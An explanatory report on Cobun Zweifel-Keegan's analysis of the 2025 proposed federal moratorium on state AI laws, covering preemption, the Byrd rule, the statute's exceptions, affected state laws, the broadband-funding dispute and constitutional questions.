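# Cobun Zweifel-Keegan on federal preemption and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws

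## Who is Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, and what was the proposed moratorium?

In May 2025, US House Republicans proposed barring states and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. They put the moratorium into a large budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan analysed the proposal as it moved through Congress. He runs the Washington office of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance.

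The IAPP (2022) announced Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's appointment in February 2022. He is a privacy and consumer protection lawyer who graduated from the University of Colorado's law school in 2016, according to Silicon Flatirons' profile, *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan*. He previously advised self-regulatory privacy programmes at BBB National Programs. His column, "A view from DC", appears in the IAPP's newsletters. He was still writing it in December 2026, when *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement* discussed proposals to regulate the speed of AI development. His main account of the House text is a longer piece from May 2025, *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, written as the committee prepared to debate the draft.

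The IAPP, founded in 2000, counts more than 100,000 professionals in its community and sells them training and certification. The association calls itself "policy neutral" in *Mission and background*. The phrase also appears in an editor's note above Zweifel-Keegan's columns, along with a statement that the IAPP publishes opinion and analysis so that members hear a range of views. The association takes no side, but its writers can have opinions, and by 2026 his column was labeled "Opinion". In the May 2025 analysis, though, he never says whether Congress should pass the moratorium. He goes little further than calling the use of a budget bill an "end-run" in a heading and remarking that critics will find the budgetary argument "contrived". Most of the piece covers how the moratorium's wording would affect laws that his readers have to comply with.

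### Preemption and reconciliation

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can also preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) gives the example of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which forbids any state rule that stops a company from offering telecommunications services. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, concluded from recent history that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

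Zweifel-Keegan distinguishes preemption from the moratorium because the moratorium came with no replacement for state laws. Preemption, he writes, "requires the federal government to commit to positive policies" in the field it takes over, so he reads the moratorium as a fallback for a Congress that could not agree on any. "Requires" is probably too strong, since the Carnegie finding describes a usual practice that allows exceptions. Others in the debate also used the terms more loosely, including state lawmakers who opposed the moratorium and wrote that it would "preempt states from acting". Still, his distinction is useful because the two sides ended up fighting about the missing federal rule.

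Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats in 2025, but opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill by keeping debate open until 60 senators vote to close it. Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster. Congress instructs its committees to change the laws in their charge to meet budget targets, the committees' drafts go into one package, and the Senate can pass that package by simple majority. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which was instructed to find $880 billion in savings over ten years, put the moratorium next to $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Zweifel-Keegan thought the placement was deliberate, because senators can strike non-budgetary provisions from a reconciliation bill under the Byrd rule.

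### From May to July 2025

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea of a moratorium at a hearing on 8 May. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had published the moratorium's text by 12 May. It began its markup, the session in which members debate and amend a draft, on 13 May. Early the next morning, it voted 29 to 24 to advance the moratorium, according to Bracy's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The House Budget Committee voted the whole package down on 16 May, but Republican leaders revived it within days.

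On 22 May the House passed the package by 215 to 214. Ballotpedia News' *House passes One Big Beautiful Bill Act budget reconciliation bill 215-214* (2025) reports that no Democrat voted for it, two Republicans voted against it and a third voted "present". The vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium itself. The IAPP reported at the time that the tax and spending provisions drew far more attention, and an attempt by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the moratorium had failed in the Rules Committee and never reached the floor.

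In June, Cruz's committee rewrote the ban as a "temporary pause" and tied it to federal broadband money. On 30 June, news spread of a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the provision. By the end of that day, she was a lead sponsor of the amendment to delete the provision, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The Senate adopted her amendment at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

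Later on 1 July the Senate passed the rest of the bill with Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). A filibuster would have blocked an ordinary bill with that little support. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July.

### What he heard at the hearing

The witnesses on 8 May were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. They urged a hands-off approach, a marked change of position for Altman among others, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*.

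Zweifel-Keegan's IAPP column on the hearing also covers the other senators, the witnesses and subjects such as technical standards and open data, but it begins with Cruz's opening statement and returns to his plans at the end. Cruz blamed former President Biden's executive order on AI for treating the technology as dangerous and laying the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications. He said state legislatures had then copied these ideas and startups would bear the cost. He described even voluntary guidance as "something out of Orwell". He promised a bill modeled on 1990s internet policy, with a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies could try out products under relaxed rules, though Zweifel-Keegan notes that the internet of the 1990s never had an explicit sandbox. The bill would also "prevent needless state over-regulation", which Zweifel-Keegan took to mean that "decisively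 preempting state AI guardrails remains a top priority" for the senator.

The rest of the hearing supports his reading. Cruz asked the witnesses whether federal rules should preempt state ones, and both Altman and Smith agreed, according to the summary in Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan was right about the aim, but his column anticipated a major bill from Cruz, and the proposal that came within days was a clause in the House budget package.

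In his analysis of the House text, Zweifel-Keegan returned to Cruz's question to the witnesses about a "learning period moratorium". He writes that it had sounded "relatively off-hand" at the time but now showed that lawmakers in the two chambers had been coordinating. The dates are consistent with that, but the phrase had been in circulation for a year, so a shared source could also explain them. In July he added, in IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee, had proposed the provision first and quickly won over leaders in both chambers and the White House. This does not establish how early they began to talk.

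### The case for a pause

Zweifel-Keegan traces the phrase to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and to the Lawfare article by Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer of R Street. The article appeared on 9 May, the day after the hearing.

Frazier and Thierer begin by noting that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months of 2025, almost eight a day, and that the vast majority were state bills. Their example is New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which would have required large AI developers to undergo a yearly third-party inspection. If a handful of states passed similar laws, developers would need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. State bills also used open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions", and did not always define AI the same way. Large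 companies can absorb the cost of complying with such rules more easily than startups can. Altman had told the senators that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Frazier and Thierer's underlying concern was competition with China, which they thought the United States might lose if its companies had to slow down.

The count is weaker than it sounds because it covers bills introduced, few of which become law. Frazier and Thierer also praise some of these bills, such as those that only set up a study. And they sometimes object to the content of bills rather than to variety among states. One of their targets is a family of bills on algorithmic discrimination from a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states, which aimed to make those laws uniform. Frazier and Thierer dislike that these bills impose duties before anyone has shown harm, and would instead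 rely on existing law after the fact.

They preferred preemption with a national standard, with the moratorium as a fallback if that proved too hard in the short term. Thierer (2025) had set out the reasoning a month earlier in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, a filing to Guthrie's committee. He conceded that Congress might not be able to agree on a federal framework, and argued that a pause would give new kinds of AI room to grow and policymakers time to find out which problems deserved regulation. As precedents, he cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

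The House text departed from Thierer's plan, which was to pause certain new AI rules, including federal ones. The House proposed to stop the enforcement of state and local laws, including those already passed, and left federal regulators alone. Zweifel-Keegan cites the R Street filing as a source of the idea but does not mention this change. It matters because states could have lost the power to enforce their existing laws under the House version, but not under Thierer's. Thierer still backed the bill. He wrote in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that without it innovators faced the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks", and that under the bill states could still pass rules that did not single out AI.

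The moratorium also had some less obvious supporters. A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, told reporters that Polis generally favoured a moratorium to give Congress time for "a true 50-state solution". A year earlier, Polis had signed the Colorado AI Act, one of the moratorium's plainest targets, while warning about a patchwork in his signing statement. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made a narrower case at a retreat that the IAPP co-hosted. He said the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the laws share concepts. He doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way, and he thought separate state regimes for the most advanced models would do real damage. His argument is more careful than one based on the number of bills, but it also implies that a patchwork can become manageable without help from Congress.

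### The states' reply

Tom Kemp, who heads California's privacy regulator, told the IAPP that the moratorium "actually reduces rights that people currently have" and that "there's nothing to fall back on". He said he would prefer a high federal floor that states could build on. Kemp and six state attorneys general wrote to Senate leaders that the ban would create a "regulatory vacuum". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said people could see it as a ten-year "free pass".

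Republicans made the same complaint. Giovanni Capriglione, who had just steered an AI law through the Texas legislature, said Congress had not managed to pass "super complicated, technical things like this for a long time". Blackburn told a Senate hearing in May that there could be no moratorium until Congress passed its own preemptive rules.

Both sides agreed that Congress had not acted and might not act soon. Thierer took this as a reason to pause state regulation, and Capriglione took it as a reason to leave the states alone. Which of them was right depends on how a pause would have affected Congress. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, expected it to be a "hand-forcing mechanism". The Carnegie Endowment draws the opposite lesson from history, that federal regulation is most likely when industry fears multiplying state requirements more than it fears a single federal rule. A ten-year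 ban would have removed that fear. Thierer's tax precedent also gives him little support here, because Congress first passed that moratorium for three years and made it permanent in 2016.

The states also argued that they could learn faster. In a letter of 3 June, state lawmakers told Congress that states can be "more nimble in their response" and that a moratorium would freeze the development of good practice "at a time when experimentation is vital". The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislatures under both parties, called states "vital laboratories of democracy". Thierer also wanted a period of learning, but he expected policymakers to learn by studying the technology, while the states expected to learn by legislating. Frazier and Thierer unintentionally give the states some support. They commend Utah for the kind of experiment the lawmakers had in mind, in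 which a state office relaxes rules for companies that help it design safeguards.

Privacy law was the closest precedent, and people drew opposite lessons from it. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, told the IAPP that Congress had never passed a privacy statute and that state legislators were now working together to keep their laws aligned. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, partly blamed the states for Congress's failure. He told a House hearing the day before the floor vote that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had resisted a federal privacy law to protect them. He wanted the moratorium in place before they grew as attached to their AI laws.

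## Which state laws would it have blocked?

The moratorium was in section 43201 of the budget bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1* (2025). The version that Zweifel-Keegan analysed would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The definitions were broad. An AI system was any tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or other simplified output "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Credit scoring would probably qualify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, accepted in the same collection of expert comments as Thierer that the definition of AI might cover advanced spreadsheets.

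Zweifel-Keegan remarks that laws with the effect of regulating AI are "innumerable", so a great deal depended on the rule of construction that followed the ban. Under that rule, a state could still enforce a law that:

- (A) has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or helping people deploy it;
- (B) has the primary purpose and effect of streamlining licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people can adopt AI more easily;
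- (C) imposes no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design, documentation, data-handling or civil liability requirement, unless the requirement comes from federal law, or comes from a generally applicable law that treats non-AI systems with "comparable functions" in the same manner; and
- (D) imposes no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

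Zweifel-Keegan describes this language as "double-negative nested exceptions to exceptions". Under (C), for example, a state could keep enforcing a law that requires every lender to explain why it rejected an applicant. The law places a requirement on a lender's AI, but it applies equally to a lender that uses a printed points table. The state could not enforce the law if it covered only lenders that use AI.

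Zweifel-Keegan concluded that the moratorium was aimed at "AI exceptionalism", meaning law that treats AI differently from other technology. It would "potentially" leave alone civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws that treat a harmful outcome the same way whether or not AI caused it. Supporters understood it the same way. According to the IAPP, Obernolte told a House hearing that states could still enforce fraud and deception laws that do not target AI.

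### Separate exceptions or joint conditions?

Zweifel-Keegan treats each item in the rule of construction as a separate way for a law to escape the moratorium. So do Frazier and Thierer (2025) in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a Q&A for R Street. But the bill joins the items with "and". Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out in the expert comments that "and" ordinarily means a law must meet every condition. On that reading, a law escapes only if legislators passed it mainly to help AI and it treats AI like other technology. A ban on fraud treats AI like other technology, but legislators didn't pass it to help AI companies. Brody (2025), in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, took this reading furthest, concluding that states could no longer enforce any civil law against a "meaningful use of a computer".

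Neither reading works if you apply it literally. If each item is enough by itself, (D) exempts every law that charges no fee. Brody noticed this problem. It also affects Zweifel-Keegan's summary, where he writes that laws which do not "impose a fee or bond" are "also exempt". That would exempt the Colorado AI Act, his first example of a law the moratorium would block. If a law must satisfy every item, the exception for generally applicable laws has almost no effect, and courts try to avoid reading a clause so that it does nothing.

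The most sensible reading is that a law had to satisfy (A), (B) or (C), and that any fee it charged also had to satisfy (D). Arnold and Bullock (2025) write in *The AI Moratorium* that Senate drafters later rearranged the paragraphs, probably to make this clear. This reading supports Zweifel-Keegan's conclusion about AI exceptionalism, though not his summary of the exceptions. To adopt it, however, a court would have had to look past the word "and". Venzke argued that the House might have meant the "and", since members left it in place when they revised the provision before passing it.

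A narrow reading of "regulating" would also have protected ordinary laws. Chilson thought the question was whether a law singles out AI, so a general fraud law would fall outside the ban and need no exception. Venzke replied that to regulate something is to control it by rules, and that speed limits regulate cars without singling them out. The text supports Venzke's reading, because the drafters would have had little need to exempt generally applicable laws if the ban did not cover them. Frazier and Thierer note that courts may presume Congress did not mean to displace state law when a statute is ambiguous, but that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption.

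### How the House changed the text on 22 May

The House revised the moratorium shortly before the floor vote through the resolution that set the terms of debate (Congressional Record, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*), so members did not vote on the new wording separately. The revised text applied to state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce" (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025).

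Brody thought the extra verbs changed nothing, because "otherwise regulating" covers every kind of regulation. One could also argue that they narrowed the ban, because "regulating" suggests a burden when it appears next to "limiting" and "restricting". On that reading, the ban would not cover a state programme that companies join voluntarily.

The reference to interstate commerce matters for the dozens of laws that govern states' own use of AI, on which Zweifel-Keegan had found the moratorium's effect "less clear". In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) thought the moratorium was unlikely to void such laws in California and New Hampshire because they do not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. He was less sure about a Maine law on facial surveillance, which also bars officials from making agreements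 with outside parties to use the technology. But agencies in any state may buy their AI from a company elsewhere, and Brody notes that the Supreme Court has interpreted interstate commerce very broadly. The new phrase might therefore have protected fewer of these laws than Haykel expected.

The revision also exempted any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty. A spokesperson for the Energy and Commerce Committee told the IAPP that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups and would help with enforcement against child sexual abuse material. This exemption was separate from the others, so the problem with "and" did not affect it. It could protect one part of a law but not another. Virginia, for example, had made it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud and also let victims sue. Haykel thought the crime would survive the House text but the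 right to sue might not. The exemption also gave states an obvious way around the moratorium, since a state could have kept a rule aimed only at AI by making it a crime to break it.

Other edits mattered less. The House limited the ban to a state's own laws, which made clear that state officials could still enforce federal ones. It joined (A) and (B) with an "or". It also removed "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system, but kept "tool" and "utility", which seem to cover both.

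### What is a "generally applicable" law?

Even on the sensible reading, most of the difficult cases depend on two phrases in (C), "generally applicable" and "comparable functions". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, finds "very little agreement among experts" about the first. According to its *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the only certainty is that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, would therefore probably not count as generally applicable. LawAI found no court decision that helps much with the harder cases.

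Tennessee's ELVIS Act is one of them. It forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, so its text doesn't single out AI, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made voices easy to copy. Haykel adds that the answer could depend on whether a court looks at the 2024 act alone or the older property law it amended. A Senate compromise in June would have made things even harder for such laws by exempting them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

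In the expert comments, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports raised a problem with the phrase "comparable functions." A law has to treat AI like other systems that do similar things, but people value AI largely because it does things nothing else could do before. Realistic deepfakes and self-driving cars have no obvious counterpart. A court could decide that a law with nothing to compare passes automatically, or that it can never pass, and the bill gives no guidance on which.

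### Four laws

The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws on automation that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Any count depends on how one reads the moratorium's exceptions.

**The Colorado AI Act.** As it stood in May 2025, before the state revised it in 2026, this act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They had to carry out impact assessments and adopt risk management policies. The act regulates AI systems by name, so the ban applies. Its main purpose is not to help people deploy AI, which rules out (A) and (B). Its documentation requirements do not come from federal law and do not apply to other kinds of software, which rules out (C). Colorado could not have enforced the act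 under any sensible reading of the moratorium. Haykel rates it "likely" void. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025), from a firm that tracks state bills, lists laws of this type among those the moratorium would "almost certainly" prohibit.

Most of the 19 comprehensive state privacy laws had provisions that apply only to automated decisions. The Texas law, which Capriglione sponsored, lets people opt out of profiling that leads to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It defines profiling as "solely automated processing" of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

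Under the bill, software that scores loan applicants and rejects some is an automated decision system, and a right to opt out of it is a data-handling requirement. To keep the right, Texas would have to show that it applies in the same way to comparable systems outside the moratorium. Hardly any such systems exist, because the bill's definition covers statistical modelling and data analytics as well as AI. The right also does not apply to a loan officer who reads the same file. So Zweifel-Keegan was probably correct that states would lose these opt-out rights. MultiState agreed, while Haykel thought this only "possible", because a court might limit the ban to laws that focus on AI.

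Steve Elkins, a Democratic state representative who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, also expected the moratorium to block its profiling provisions, "even though the words 'artificial intelligence' are nowhere to be found" in them. He told the IAPP that profiling methods range from regression analysis to neural networks and that no judge or jury could find the point where AI begins. The House definitions make his prediction stronger, because they already cover regression as statistical modelling, so a court might not have needed to find that point.

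Frazier and Thierer seem to have overlooked how much this definition covers. They suggest that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems", but automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium would have barred states from regulating. Thierer had written in the expert comments that the moratorium would rightly limit "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on such systems.

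Zweifel-Keegan expected the rest of each privacy law to survive if it was severable, meaning that it could operate without the blocked provisions. The text leaves some doubt, because it bars states from enforcing a "law or regulation" and the House used the narrower phrase "any provision of a law" only for the criminal exemption. Haykel assumes that the whole Texas act would be void if the opt-out counted as regulating AI. Zweifel-Keegan's view is more plausible, because (C) is about individual requirements and supporters of the moratorium said they wanted general privacy rules to stand. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, also thought it reasonable to read the bill as sparing state privacy law, but she warned in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) that "we can't count on" courts to agree.

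Collin Walke, a lawyer who had worked on privacy bills as a Democratic member of the Oklahoma House, did not expect the moratorium to block state privacy laws. So many states had them that including them would be "a big legal fight", and most companies could already comply, so they no longer had a reason to push back. He and Elkins may not disagree much, since Elkins was talking about the profiling provisions and Walke about privacy laws in general. But Walke's argument does not account for companies facing enforcement. Such a company would have a reason to push back even if the rest of its industry did not, and Arnold and Bullock think it could probably have gone to court to stop the enforcement.

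**Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act**, a 2008 law, requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and lets people sue. The law does not mention AI, but Zweifel-Keegan asked whether the moratorium might still affect it if all the technologies it covers fall within the federal definition of AI. He did not answer the question.

Some of the systems covered by Illinois's biometric privacy act may not be AI. A simple fingerprint reader, for example, can work by fixed rules. But it could still count as an automated decision system, because it classifies a print as a match or not in place of a human guard. That would leave few systems outside the moratorium to compare with face recognition software. Illinois could answer that its law is about collecting the data and applies in the same way to every method of collection. Jake Karr of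 New York University, who opposed the moratorium, gives the act as an example of a generally applicable law, while Brody lists it among the laws the moratorium would eliminate. The act would probably stay in force on the sensible reading and be blocked if a law must meet every condition, so Zweifel-Keegan had good reason to leave the question open.

The Illinois Human Rights Act bans employment discrimination by any means, with or without AI. A 2024 amendment added rules for employers that use AI, including a duty to tell employees about it. Haykel expected the moratorium to void the amendment. But the original ban makes an employer liable for rejecting applicants because of their race, whether a manager or software rejects them. That satisfies (C) if a court describes the software's function as deciding whom to hire. If the court instead describes it as screening thousands of applications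 in an afternoon, there may be nothing comparable. The first description seems more natural, because the act regulates the hiring decision, not its speed. MultiState accordingly listed general anti-discrimination laws among those that would probably survive.

The result changes if a law must meet every condition, because Illinois did not ban discrimination in order to help people deploy AI. The criminal exemption would rarely help, because states mostly enforce civil rights through civil cases. Federal civil rights law would still have applied, but Brody points out that, unlike most state laws, it does not forbid stores to discriminate against women. A woman turned away by a store's software might then have had no legal claim.

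## Could a budget bill do this, and would it have survived in court?

The moratorium's scope would have mattered only if the provision could stay in the budget bill. The Byrd rule, which became a permanent part of the Congressional Budget Act in 1990, lets any senator object to "extraneous" provisions in a reconciliation bill. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the chamber's rules. If the officer upholds the objection, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

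Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of the Byrd rule's six tests. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to the provision's non-budgetary purpose. A ban on enforcing state laws involves no federal spending by itself. But Weil (2025) writes in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that a provision with no budgetary effect of its own can stay if it is a "necessary term or condition" of one that has such an effect.

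### The Commerce Department's $500 million

The draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) opened the moratorium's section with the $500 million for the Department of Commerce, but did not explain how the money related to state laws. Zweifel-Keegan worked out the argument the committee seemed to be preparing. The department would spend the money on commercial AI, and if a patchwork of state laws slowed its spread, the department could not modernise its systems "effectively and efficiently". The moratorium would therefore help the department carry out the purchase.

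He offered this as an inference, and others saw the same link. House Republicans may have made the moratorium relevant to the budget by tying it to AI spending, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Frazier and Thierer also report that supporters pointed to the $500 million. Supporters also argued that a uniform national market would raise tax revenue by growing the economy, an argument Zweifel-Keegan does not mention.

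Weil thought neither kind of argument could work. State AI laws might affect what federal agencies pay for software, but he called such effects "highly attenuated". He also wrote that it "strains credulity" that a department needs a ten-year ban on state laws to update its own computers. The ban covered much that was unrelated to the purchase, such as state rules on cloned voices or hiring software.

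He also had two precedents from 2021. The parliamentarian had advised that a higher minimum wage did not belong in a reconciliation bill, although the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected it to have substantial effects on the budget. She gave the same advice about legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both measures would have affected federal spending more directly than the moratorium. Some Republicans also had doubts, including Senator John Cornyn of Texas, who told Fortune (2025), "I don't know whether it will pass the Byrd Rule."

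Senate Republicans replaced the House text before anyone could find out whether it broke the Byrd rule. Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Global Tech (2025), thought the senators made the change because they expected that the House text would probably break it. That fits Zweifel-Keegan's remark that critics would find the link to the Commerce Department contrived. Weil had expected Republicans to hope that nobody objected, to pressure or replace the parliamentarian, or to overrule her. Cruz instead made the ban a condition of receiving a grant.

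### How much broadband money was at stake?

Cruz's committee proposed to add $500 million to BEAD, the federal broadband fund, and to let states use it for AI infrastructure. States that took the money would have to pause their AI laws. This was much easier to describe as a "term or condition" of spending, since Congress often attaches conditions to grants. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted the provision on the weekend of 21 June, a decision the Covington lawyers still called "a surprise move". Zweifel-Keegan made a redline of the Senate's changes, according to the IAPP.

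The committee published an updated text on 25 June, and senators immediately disagreed about how much money it put at risk. BEAD already had $42.45 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the fund, had "obligated", or legally committed, this money to the states. The states still needed federal approval before spending it on construction.

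Cruz said the pause applied only to states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". His office said CBO had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text held the whole fund "hostage".

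The dispute was about three clauses of the 25 June text:

- Subsection (p) said that no money "made available to carry out this section" could be obligated for the spending of a state "or any other subgrantee" that did not comply with the pause.
- Subsection (q) contained the pause itself. It applied to any state to which money "under this section" was obligated after the bill became law.
- An addition to subsection (g) let NTIA "deobligate", or take back, "grant funds awarded" to a state that did not comply.

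"This section" meant the whole BEAD statute, which covered the original $42.45 billion. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that (p) would therefore freeze the entire fund. NTIA had committed the money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not pay its contractors until it agreed to stop enforcing that law, even if it never asked for any of the new money.

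Arnold and Bullock read the text more narrowly. They thought (p) and (q) affected only money that NTIA committed after the bill became law, not the original grants. The addition to (g) had no such limit. A state that took any of the new money and then broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband grant. A state that took none would be at risk only if NTIA withdrew its original grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and then offered the money again with the new condition.

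Their reading is the safer one. Cantwell's reading depends on treating money as newly obligated when a state passes it on to a contractor. The word "subgrantee" gives her some support. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also called a similar reading reasonable. But even the narrower reading contradicted Cruz's summary, because it put old money at risk in any state that took new money.

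The bill set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk contracts, and an equal split of the remaining $475 million would have given each state less than $10 million. A state that cared about its AI laws could easily have turned that down, and then the pause would not have been national. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the programme, said the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". The Center for American Progress pointed out that the most plausible way to achieve this was to make every state's broadband money depend on compliance.

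By 26 June the parliamentarian had reopened her review. The next day Senate Democrats announced her advice that the provision complied with the Byrd rule if its conditions covered only the new $500 million. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), this meant the text had to make that limit plain. The rule pushed the moratorium towards being optional, the opposite of what Lutnick had described.

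Republicans then rewrote the clauses. *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, contains her compromise with Cruz. It cut the pause to five years and changed clauses (p) and (q) to refer to the new $500 million instead of "this section". The Center for American Progress accepted that the rewrite had dealt with nearly all its concerns about the broadband fund.

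Under (g), NTIA could now take money back only from a state that had received some of the new funds, but it could still take back any "grant funds awarded", not just the new funds. Cruz's office acknowledged that a state that took the extra money could lose BEAD funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Utah might have put $317 million at risk by accepting a few million dollars.

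Cantwell also raised the new objection that Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong". The compromise text did not expressly give Lutnick this power, but states needed his department's approval. Her worry about federal pressure was plausible, since President Trump later issued an executive order tying leftover BEAD money to "onerous" state AI laws, according to Fierce Network's *New Senate bill wants to secure BEAD non-deployment funds*.

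Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, raised a further objection that the parliamentarian had apparently not considered. Subsection (q) forbade participating states from enforcing their AI laws, so a company could probably have relied on it in court. A promise not to enforce AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but a right for outside companies to sue is hard to call a "necessary" condition because those companies are not parties to the grant. They suggested making the loss of the new money the only penalty for a state that enforced its AI laws. The compromise text did not do this, so a senator might still have had grounds for a Byrd rule objection.

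### Was a moratorium easier to defend than preemption?

The Byrd rule governs how Congress passes a law, and a provision that satisfies it can still be unconstitutional. Zweifel-Keegan thought legal challenges to the House moratorium were "almost certain". He wrote that the moratorium was "potentially more defendable under principles of federalism" than preemption, which in his view needs a positive federal policy. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent, but added that AI's connection to interstate commerce was "almost certainly more attenuated" than that of taxes on online sales.

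Frazier and Thierer did not accept the distinction between a moratorium and preemption. They classed the House text as express preemption because it expressly prohibited states from enforcing certain laws. A court would probably have agreed, because a statute's legal effect does not depend on whether its supporters call it a moratorium.

The lack of a federal policy could also have made the moratorium harder to defend. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, the Carnegie article on the history of preemption, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found a "key conceptual confusion" in the debate because people were arguing about preemption in the abstract instead of whether Congress should regulate AI. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

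The leading case is Murphy v. NCAA (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred most states from authorising sports betting. The Court said that a valid preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives to Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors, not states.

Congress can meet the second requirement without writing detailed rules for an industry. The Court's own example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws on airlines' prices, routes and services. Although the act is worded as a command to the states, the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. So Zweifel-Keegan and the Carnegie article both seem to require slightly more than the Court does, since a federal law can preempt state rules mainly by leaving companies free of them.

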